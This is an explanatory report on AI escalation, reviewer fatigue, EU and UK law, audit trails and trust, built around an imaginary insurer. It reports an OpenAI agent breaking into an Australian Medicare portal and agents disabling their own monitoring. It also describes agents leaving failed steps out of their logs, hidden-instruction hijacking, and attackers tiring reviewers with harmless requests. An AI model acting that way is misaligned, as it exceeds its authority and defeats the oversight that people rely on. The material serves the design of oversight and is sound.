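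If no one reviews a case in time, following the AI's recommendation is reasonable when little is at stake. A €300 payment with a 2% chance of being wrong costs €6 on average, and holding it over a weekend may be worse. But an overloaded team can then end up approving cases without reading them. If the sorting rule sends 4,000 claims a month to three reviewers, 200 arrive each working day and the reviewers have time for 96 full checks, so 104 claims a day take effect unread. If unread claims wait instead, 2,080 customers are waiting after a month. That is worse for those customers in the short run, but the manager will find out that the team is overloaded.

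Stopping is the usual default for AI agents. The Singapore Consensus describes an agent that pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Anthropic follows the same principle when Claude Code runs unattended. The software ends the process if the agent reaches its limit of blocked actions.

Waiting can also do damage. Holding the roof claim stops the refusal letter, but the rain still comes in. Suppose the weekend's rain would add €8,000 of damage and there is a 30% chance that the insurer owes for the roof. Waiting then costs the insurer €2,400 on average, while a tarpaulin costs €400. This is why, under the insurer's rule, emergency work goes ahead if the adjuster doesn't answer, even though nobody has decided the claim.

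Reverting suits actions the AI has already taken. If the AI has ended hotel payments for a family whose house flooded, and nobody answers the reviewer's question about it, the software can restore the payments. The insurer risks paying for a few more nights, while the family would otherwise have nowhere to stay. But the insurer can't count on getting back €40,000 paid to a fraudster. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished, so its developer has to build a way to undo the move before the agent starts.

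### When the AI asks for help

An AI agent can also raise a case by asking for clarification. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. The user could have answered "Which of these jobs is yours?" in a few seconds. Such a question is also harder to answer without reading than a request with an approve button.

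At the insurer, the best person to ask is often the customer. If the AI had asked when the pipe burst, the kitchen floor claim might never have needed an adjuster. But the AI had picked up the wrong date without noticing a conflict, so it had no reason to ask. Agents can raise only the doubts they detect, and the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in how unsure they had to be before they escalated.

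In Claude Code, a classifier separate from the agent does the blocking, and Claude Code returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the return doesn't depend on the agent's doubts. The agent receives the reason for each block and an instruction not to work around it.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger this rule. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, its false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean that three harmless actions in a row were all blocked about once in 16 million times. Reaching 20 false alarms would take 5,000 harmless actions on average. In practice, an agent that keeps trying variations of the same step will get several blocks close together, which is a good reason to involve the user.

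The rule is weaker at stopping an agent that keeps trying dangerous actions, because it counts only the actions that the classifier catches. On real cases, Anthropic measured a 17% chance that an attempt to exceed the agent's authority would get through. If an agent made three such attempts and the misses were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. An insurer that wanted more protection could return irreversible actions to a person after the first block, but this would cause more interruptions.

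*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a control layer, called the legal interlock, between an agent and the acts it wants to carry out. The agent could not create, suppress or avoid an escalation. Once a person approved an act, the interlock would carry out exactly that act. This would protect against an agent that hides a problem or does something different once it has permission. Agents should still be able to ask questions, however, since an agent may detect an ambiguity that no rule covers.

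### Why more escalation can make decisions worse

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that, beyond some point, escalating every slightly odd case as a precaution makes a system less safe, because each request uses up attention that a more dangerous one will need later.

Turan models a person who reviews the actions of a coding agent. Let ℓ be a request's place in the sequence and C the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

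r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous command in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the chance is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because it was not sent to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold makes the first kind of miss rarer but the second more common.

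| Requests before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan did not measure fatigue in real people and acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. An ordinary workplace should not aim to escalate 64% of its cases, because two thirds of the actions in this set needed approval or blocking, whereas 2% of the insurer's recommendations are wrong.

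The insurer can still put its own figures into the model. Suppose it has three reviewers who each work 20 days a month. They catch 75% of the errors in the first 25 files of the day, and the rate then falls by two percentage points per file to a minimum of 20%. The sorting rule still selects the riskiest claims, but the reviewers open them in random order.

| Claims sent to reviewers per month | Files per reviewer per day | Errors among them | Average detection rate | Errors caught |
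|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 60 | 75% | 45 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| 2,400 | 40 | 118 | 69% | 81 |
| 4,000 | 67 | 150 | 52% | 77 |
| 10,000 | 167 | 200 | 33% | 65 |

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they see all 10,000 claims than when they see only the 1,500 most likely to be wrong. When the queue grows from 1,500 claims to 4,000, they catch 26 errors among the added claims but miss 23 more among the original 1,500, so the total caught rises by only 3.

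The order of the files matters a great deal. If each reviewer opened the 25 riskiest files first every morning, the team would still catch the original 75 errors and add about 19 from the rest, for a total of 94. In this model, a longer queue does harm only when routine files come before risky ones. An insurer can sort the day's claims each morning, though urgent ones will arrive in the afternoon. A programmer supervising an agent can't sort its requests, because they come one at a time and the agent waits for each answer, so the main remedy is for the agent to send fewer requests. The Singapore Consensus notes that Microsoft has argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

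Someone could also tire reviewers on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious command behind a stream of harmless ones, with C = 25. Under a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, a malicious command sent after 50 harmless actions is about the 45th request the reviewer sees, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. Under a policy that escalates 26%, the reviewer always catches it until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, but misses it 80% of the time by 250. A fraudster could try this on the insurer by submitting dozens of small, odd claims on the morning of a large false one.

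*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes setting the rate of escalation in advance. If too many requests came in, the response would be either to narrow the agent's authority or to add a second approver. Narrowing the agent's authority is better for the insurer, because a second approver from the same team of three would double the reading just when the team had fallen behind. The proposal also calls for recording each approval against a named person, which makes careless approvals traceable but doesn't give approvers more time to read.

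An overloaded team may show no obvious sign of trouble. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can persist long before a specific failure gets past reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the insurer's reviewers request documents for the same share of €20,000 claims as of €1,000 claims, or have stopped requesting them, the queue is probably too long.

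Some escalations come from unclear standards instead. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human reviewers may agree more or less. At the insurer, though, anyone unsure what "poor maintenance" covers will keep escalating roof claims until they receive the director's decision in writing.

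### What European and British law require

If a refusal takes effect because nobody answered an escalation, no person has made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions in the EU, then applies if the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

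The insurer therefore needs a way for customers to escalate refusals themselves. The person who handles the objection must have the authority to pay the claim, or they cannot correct a wrong refusal.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score falls under Article 22. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from the German agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, a supplier's fraud score might count as an automated decision under Article 22 if the insurer's staff refuse nearly every claim with a high score, even though a person makes the final decision.

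The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a reviewer who approves refusals without examining them may not count as meaningful involvement. A British insurer could automate refusals of roof claims more easily than one in the EU, but both would need staff who can reconsider those refusals.

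The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, and stay aware of automation bias.

The organisation using the system has to give those powers to suitable people. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they need competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises companies that treat an organisational chart as enough to prove human oversight. The insurer could give stronger evidence with written spending limits, training records and a count of files per reviewer. The Act sets no maximum number of files, so how much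 support is enough is open to argument.

Article 26 also requires organisations to escalate some cases externally. If an organisation has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident as soon as it identifies one. Financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor their systems by following their own sector's governance rules.

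These duties apply later than lawmakers first planned. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as credit assessment and recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. The regulation also softens a separate duty, requiring companies to support their employees' AI literacy instead of the previous requirement to ensure it.

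Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by December 2027 comes under the rules for listed uses only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A private company could therefore run an older system for years without the Act's oversight duties, though the GDPR would still apply.

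These duties may not apply to the imaginary insurer at all. The list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not mention household claims. IAPP nevertheless includes routing insurance claims among the uses for which a company should have a written, approved explanation of its classification.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how slowly a case can move between organisations. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

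| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
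| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI may have had nothing to escalate for the first 54 days, because it said it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing its models' past activity. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher who blames the lack of live monitoring. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. A rule like Claude Code's might have returned the task to a researcher at that point, but only if it counted refusals by outside websites as well as blocks by OpenAI's own software.

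OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, sees this as the clearest evidence yet that OpenAI was failing to identify and disclose such incidents properly. OpenAI said in a September statement about its incidents, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. That may explain some hesitation about minor oddities in testing, but it is a poor excuse here because the agent had entered another organisation's server, and companies have long had ways of reporting that.

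The message went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed before staff began to check whether the vulnerability was real. Agreeing in advance on a duty officer to contact could have saved several days.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident of this kind. Uncertainty about how unusual the incident was delayed discussion of its wider implications. Staff at the agency could recognise a software flaw, but the reporting route gave them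 no clear reason to tell the prime minister's office that an AI agent had found and used it.

Government bodies also fail to report many of their security incidents. According to ASD (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, only 35% of the government entities it surveyed reported at least half of the incidents they observed on their networks in 2024.

The review recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers accepted all 18 recommendations and plan a regulator that could penalise companies for not notifying the government quickly. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but considered the incident unacceptable. A deadline running from a company's discovery of an incident could have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI's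 email, but not the 54 days before that. The regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, which might help outsiders find problems a company has missed.

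## What the audit trail must record

OpenAI could discover the Medicare breach in August because it still had records of what its agent had done in June. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) notes that AI incidents and near misses often become visible only when someone analyses the logs. An organisation cannot fill gaps in its logs months later, so it has to decide in advance which questions it will want to answer.

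### One claim, field by field

An audit trail should connect what the software did with what people decided. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that after something goes wrong, organisations often can't work out which version of a system was running or who had approved it. The imaginary insurer could avoid this by keeping the following record of the kitchen floor claim.

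| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Input and source | Form, photographs and plumber's invoice from the customer, 9 March; document reader extracts 12 November as the date of damage | Where did the wrong date come from? |
| Model and version | Claims model 4.2; document reader 1.8 | Which other claims went through the same software? |
| Instructions | Claims instructions, version 31; January policy wording | Did the AI depart from its instructions, or were they wrong? |
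| Output and confidence | Refuse because of a slow leak; 97% | Do confidence scores match how often the AI is right? |
| Reason for routing | Recommended refusal above €1,000; sorting rule, version 7 | Why did a person see this claim? |
| What the reviewer saw | Recommendation, then form, photographs and invoice; screen layout, version 12 | Could the reviewer have found the mistake? |
| Time | File open for 15 minutes, invoice for 4 | Did the reviewer have time to check? |
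| Decision and reason | Named reviewer overrides: two dates on the invoice, pipe burst on 3 March | Was the override justified, and do others give the same reason? |
| Escalation | To a named senior adjuster, 10 March: does the policy cover the floor as well as the pipe? Answer on 11 March: yes | Who settled the claim, and did they have the authority? |
| Action | Payment of €1,800, 11 March | Did the insurer do what the adjuster decided? |
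| Outcome | No appeal; analyst confirms the payment in May | Was the final decision right? |

The version numbers are useful only if the insurer also keeps the old versions. It should store the recommendation too, because a language model may give a different answer when someone runs the same claim again. The record can include the AI's written explanation as another output, but not as proof of how the AI reached its recommendation.

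Many approval records contain little more than a name and a time. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved or which rules applied. It proposes storing a snapshot of the evidence the reviewer received, along with the version of the software that displayed it. If the insurer stored only a list of attached files, nobody could later tell whether a reviewer had overlooked the second date or never received the invoice.

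The 8,500 claims a month that no reviewer sees need the same record, without the reviewer's fields. After the analyst noticed the problem with two dates, the insurer could find the smaller claims it had wrongly refused only because it had kept their invoices and the dates the document reader had extracted.

The audit trail needs more entries when an AI acts on its own. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends logging the tools such a system uses, the settings it gives them and the results. From an entry such as "customer paid", the insurer couldn't tell whether an agent had sent the customer €1,800 once or twice.

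### Making the record hard to alter

A reviewer who confirmed a bad refusal might later want to rewrite the recorded reason to make it look better. Access controls make that harder, and a hash chain makes it detectable. A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype that uses SHA-256, a standard method, to compute each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash.

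A much cruder fingerprint shows how the chain works. Each fingerprint is the remainder when 3 times the previous fingerprint (0 for the first record) plus the payment in euros is divided by 97. For a first payment of €1,800, the remainder is 54. For a second payment of €300, 3 × 54 + 300 = 462, which leaves 74. Suppose someone then changes the first payment to €1,300.

| Record | Payment | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
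|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,800, now €1,300 | 54 | 39 |
| 2 | €300 | 74 | 29 |
| 3 | €640 | 86 | 48 |

An auditor who recomputes the fingerprints will find they no longer match. The forger could replace the 54 with 39, but the second fingerprint would then be wrong, and correcting each fingerprint would make the next one wrong, through to the end of the file. In this toy version, the forger could also pick an amount that leaves the same remainder, such as €1,703. SHA-256 is designed to make such substitutions practically impossible.

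A forger who controls the whole file can still recompute every later hash, and the altered chain will pass the check. Deleting the newest records also leaves a valid chain. For stronger protection, Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures or registering hashes with an outside service. The insurer could send the last hash of each day to its external auditor. If someone then rewrote an earlier record, the chain would no longer produce the hash the auditor had received.

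These safeguards preserve entries whether or not they are true. A hash chain would have preserved the document reader's wrong date, and it would also preserve "all documents checked" from a reviewer who had opened none of them. If nobody wrote down a phone call to the plumber, the log won't contain it. The insurer can look for some missing records by comparing the log with its bank statements, since a payment without a matching record must have bypassed the log.

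Ojewale and colleagues also caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. At the insurer, a wrong date came before a wrong recommendation, but the AI might have recommended refusal anyway because of the photographs. If the insurer has stored the inputs and old versions, an analyst can rerun the claim several times with the March date and see whether the recommendation changes.

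### Keeping the log away from the agent

An agent that writes its own log can leave out the step that went wrong. It may do so without intending to deceive, since a language model summarising its work can describe the step it planned instead of the one it took. An outsider who takes over the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in an uploaded document, could also use it to delete the evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

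Separate software should therefore write the log, and the agent should be able to act only through that software. At the insurer, the agent would send each payment request to a gateway. Only the gateway would have the login for the bank account, and it would store a record before making each payment. The agent couldn't edit or delete these records.

Bindschaedler and colleagues call this credential confinement. Before AI agents, the person who approved a change to shared software typically also held the login used to make it. Now the agent may hold the login while the person approves on another screen, so the change can go ahead without approval. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the agent can reach the user's credentials.

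In this design, the gateway also compares the approval with the action about to happen. If the amount changes after the adjuster approves a payment, the gateway blocks the payment. If the adjuster cuts a proposed payment from €6,400 to €4,900, the gateway stores the proposal, the change and the result, and pays only €4,900.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea by reconstructing records for 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This makes it plausible that organisations can build such records, but they did not compare the design with an approval system in use. The protection also depends on the gateway and the log being trustworthy. In a small company, one administrator may control both, which is another reason to send the daily hash to someone outside the company.

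### What the insurer can calculate

Suppose the supplier updates the claims model on 1 May. The insurer counts the overrides among its 1,500 reviewed claims in the month before and the month after, with the same number of claims of each type.

| Case type | Reviewed claims per month | Overrides in April | Overrides in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | 600 | 30 (5%) | 12 (2%) |
| Water damage | 500 | 40 (8%) | 30 (6%) |
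| Theft | 300 | 24 (8%) | 18 (6%) |
| Foreign medical bills | 100 | 6 (6%) | 30 (30%) |
| All | 1,500 | 100 (6.7%) | 90 (6.0%) |

After the update, the override rate for foreign medical bills rose fivefold. The overall rate still fell slightly, because these bills are only one fifteenth of the reviewed claims and the rates for the other three groups fell modestly. A manager who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the update had helped.

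A jump in overrides is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model got worse. Bindschaedler and colleagues use disagreement with reviewers as a stand-in for the outcome of a review, not as a measure of correctness. Perhaps a new reviewer took over the medical bills in May and rejects too many. If all the reviewers reject more bills than before, the model is more likely the cause, and an adjuster can find out by reading the 30 files. In their translation data, Bindschaedler and colleagues traced added disagreement with the recorded decisions to a single rule that let some texts skip review.

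The insurer can find a failing group this way only if it has thought to track that group. "Invoices with two dates" was not a case type, and the analyst discovered the problem by reading the reviewers' reasons. Splitting claims into ever smaller groups also produces false alarms. Among 100 groups in which nothing has changed, about five will show a difference that looks significant at the usual 95% level.

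Appeals provide evidence of whether decisions were right, which override rates do not. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims in a month, 80 customers appeal and it reverses 20 of the refusals. The 25% success rate on appeal is likely to overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong, because customers with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Counting only the 20 reversals gives 2%, which is too low because some customers accept a wrong refusal. If an adjuster rereads 100 of the 920 uncontested refusals and finds two mistakes, the best estimate is about 18 wrong refusals among the 920, for a total of 38, or 3.8% of all refusals. Because the sample is small, the number of uncontested mistakes could be anywhere from about 5 to 65.

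Appeals also take time to arrive. In June, the insurer will have had longer to receive appeals against April's refusals than against May's, which alone will make the new model look better. A fair comparison counts only appeals that arrived within a fixed period after each decision, such as 30 days.

The insurer should also look at the spread of review times within each case type, because an average of 15 minutes could mean that every claim got a proper check, or that reviewers spent 2 minutes on half the files and 28 on the rest. Even the spread can mislead, since the log records how long a file was open, including any time the reviewer was away from it. A fall in review time is more worrying if reviewers also catch fewer of the planted test cases.

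The insurer can compare performance before and after an update only if it knows the update happened. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may continue to patch or retrain a model after an organisation starts using it. If the supplier changes the model but keeps the name "4.2", the insurer will mix results from two systems. The contract should require notice of every change, and the insurer can run a fixed set of old claims through the model each week to detect changes the supplier didn't announce.

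### Logging rules and unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems from the same delayed dates as its oversight duties. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

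Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The supplier of a credit-scoring system, for example, has no such list. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act's documentation and record-keeping rules for high-risk systems use the word "traceability" once, without defining it, and don't mention agents.

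A company could therefore keep a log that complies with Article 12 and still be unable to explain a decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the wording of the recording duty yet fail as evidence that human oversight was possible. IAPP expects companies to be able to produce records that name the reviewer and show that person's authority, what triggered the intervention, the escalation route, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The insurer's record of the kitchen floor claim would cover most of this.

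Articles 19 and 26 set how long logs must be kept. Suppliers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the European Commission gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may require something different. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that those records were not designed to be detailed enough to trace what caused a decision. Under Article 21, authorities can also ask suppliers for logs that the suppliers control.

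Six months would be a short retention period for an insurer. If a customer contests a refusal in the eighth month, the explanation may no longer exist, so the insurer should keep the record at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development in July.

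The draft standards are more specific than the Act. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft calls for log entries during routine operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention, and for failed operations, retries and escalations. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. That would help an authority inspect the whole system, but a customer who contests a refusal needs the record of that one decision. If a harm is irreversible, the draft requires the logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

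Insurance law could matter more to the imaginary insurer than the Act, which may not class household claims as high-risk. EIOPA's (2025) opinion on AI governance covers record-keeping. According to the law firm William Fry, the opinion applies existing insurance law to AI systems without extending the Act's high-risk requirements to all of them. *Understanding the Implications of Europe’s Latest AI Regulatory Guidance*, published by the credit insurers' trade body ICISA, interprets the opinion as calling for comprehensive audit trails, so that firms can reproduce results and hold people accountable.

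### Customers' privacy and reviewers' privacy

The more an insurer stores, the more it intrudes on its customers. The kitchen floor record includes photographs of someone's home, and a medical bill is even more sensitive. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to keep personal content in logs to a minimum and to prefer information about a text over the text itself. But if the insurer had followed this advice strictly and kept no invoices, the analyst could not have confirmed that the other refusals had the same fault.

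As a compromise, the insurer can keep the documents in the claims file, under stricter access rules, and put only their hashes and locations in the log. It can then delete the documents on schedule without breaking the hash chain. Until then, an auditor can check that they are the ones the reviewer saw. Afterward, the insurer can still calculate override rates but can't reconstruct the individual decision. The chain should not include even hashes of dates of birth or other short items, because software can try every possible value until one matches.

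The log also contains a minute-by-minute account of each reviewer's day. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance of workers. Yet the insurer needs reviewers' names to check that they had the authority to decide, and to find out whether a rise in overrides comes from one person. It could use names only when investigating particular claims, report review times and override rates only for the whole team, and log every search of the records. If managers ranked reviewers by time spent on each file, reviewers would have a reason to leave files open longer than they needed.

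Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The insurer should explain the log at the same time, including who can read it.

### Whether keeping records improves decisions

An audit trail helps people find out what happened, but that doesn't mean it improves decisions. Ojewale and colleagues built their prototype to show that logging is practical, and Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed past approvals. Neither group measured whether people made fewer mistakes when someone kept a record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments to test whether people behave differently when an audit is available.

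A reviewer who expects an auditor to read the stated reason may check the invoice more carefully, or may just write a longer reason. A large insurer could test this by telling a random half of its reviewers each month which of their decisions later proved wrong, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

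## How trust changes as people see more results

Reviewers form an opinion of the AI even if nobody tells them which of their decisions were wrong. After a month of recommendations that looked right, a reviewer at the imaginary insurer may say they trust the AI more. They may also check it less, and their decisions may get better or worse. The insurer has to measure all three separately, because one can change without the others. Researchers know a fair amount about how stated trust changes with experience, less about checking, and very little about whether decisions improve.

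### Muir's stages and the pasteurisation plant

In 1994, Muir, who studied how people supervise automatic machinery, proposed that trust in a machine grows in stages, much as trust between people does. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) traces these stages to a 1985 model of close relationships. Trust starts with predictability, when a person sees the machine behave consistently. It develops into dependability, when the person concludes that the machine is reliable in general, and finally into faith, when the person expects it to perform well in situations that are new to it. A reviewer might first notice that the AI treats every cracked windscreen the same way, then decide that it is reliable on claims in general, and eventually accept its recommendation on a type of heating system that is new to both of them.

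Muir and Moray's experiments, published as *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave the pumps on automatic or control them by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation appeared. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even if the plant's overall performance was unaffected. When participants trusted the automation, they used it and monitored it less.

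Two of the results don't fit the idea that trust builds in stages. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. The stages also seemed to come in the opposite order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start and predictability the best at the end. Later experiments did not confirm that order either. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with students and found that dependability predicted trust better than faith did. Jieun Lee found the same for a simulated plant and for partly automated cars, though the plant experiment had only 12 participants. Muir's emphasis on apparent competence has held up better than the sequence of stages.

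In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how trust changes after a fault. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust fell when the fault occurred and began to recover even while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. John Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials.

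The same dissertation shows that people judge automation partly by comparing it with themselves. Operators' trust, confidence in their own manual control and individual bias together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. A reviewer who isn't confident judging foreign medical bills may therefore follow the AI on them even if they don't trust it much. Operators also checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. These experiments support a link between trust and checking, but they don't show that people who come to trust a machine make better decisions.

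### A simple model of trust

A short formula can make the effect of results on trust easier to follow. Let a stand for a person's good experience with the AI and b for the bad. Then

trust = a / (a + b).

The starting values represent what the person expects before seeing any results. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 or more to b. The table uses 6 for each failure to represent the idea that people take failures harder.

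| Results so far | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Then one failure | 22 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Then 66 more successes | 88 | 8 | 0.92 |

After the 20 successes, a is 11 times b, so a failure that adds 6 to b takes 6 × 11 = 66 further successes to offset. If failures counted the same as successes, trust would fall only to 0.88 and recover after 11 successes. The weight of 6 is an assumption, chosen to illustrate a strong asymmetry.

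When a person already expects success, a failure lowers their trust more than another success raises it, even if they weigh both equally. At a trust level of 0.92, one more success adds about 0.3 percentage points, while a failure takes away 3.7. The person learns more from the failure because they expected it less. A sharp drop in trust after an error is therefore evidence of overreaction only if it is larger than equal weighting would predict.

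The timing of a failure matters too. In the next table, the same failure comes either early or late.

| Failure comes after | Trust before | Trust after | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 12 |
| 20 successes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 66 |

An early failure damages trust more than a late one because the person has seen few good results to weigh against it. After a late failure, though, the person takes longer to regain the high level of trust they had.

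### Whether people weight errors more heavily

The pasteurisation experiments are fairly consistent with the idea that people weigh failures heavily. Participants lost trust after faults that did no harm, and in Lee and Moray's experiment trust did not fully recover. However, the pump in that experiment was still faulty while trust was recovering, so participants had good reason to trust it less than before.

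People seem to forgive isolated errors quickly. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants judged 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an AI's advice. Their stated trust fell after an error but recovered rapidly, whether the error came early or late. With only 14 cases, recovery could not have required 66 successes. Trust followed a similar pattern in an automated driving experiment, *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019). According to Jieun Lee, drivers' trust kept rising during fault-free driving and dipped only right after a fault.

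The timing of an error affected how much Kahr's participants relied on the advice more than it affected their stated trust. They relied on the advice less after an early error, but not significantly less after a late one, even though their stated trust had fallen. The model correctly predicts that an early error does more damage, but it also predicts slower recovery from a late error, whereas Kahr and colleagues found that recovery was quicker. One possible reason is that people forget. If a reviewer remembers only the last ten cases, an error stops affecting trust after ten more cases, however much it counted at first.

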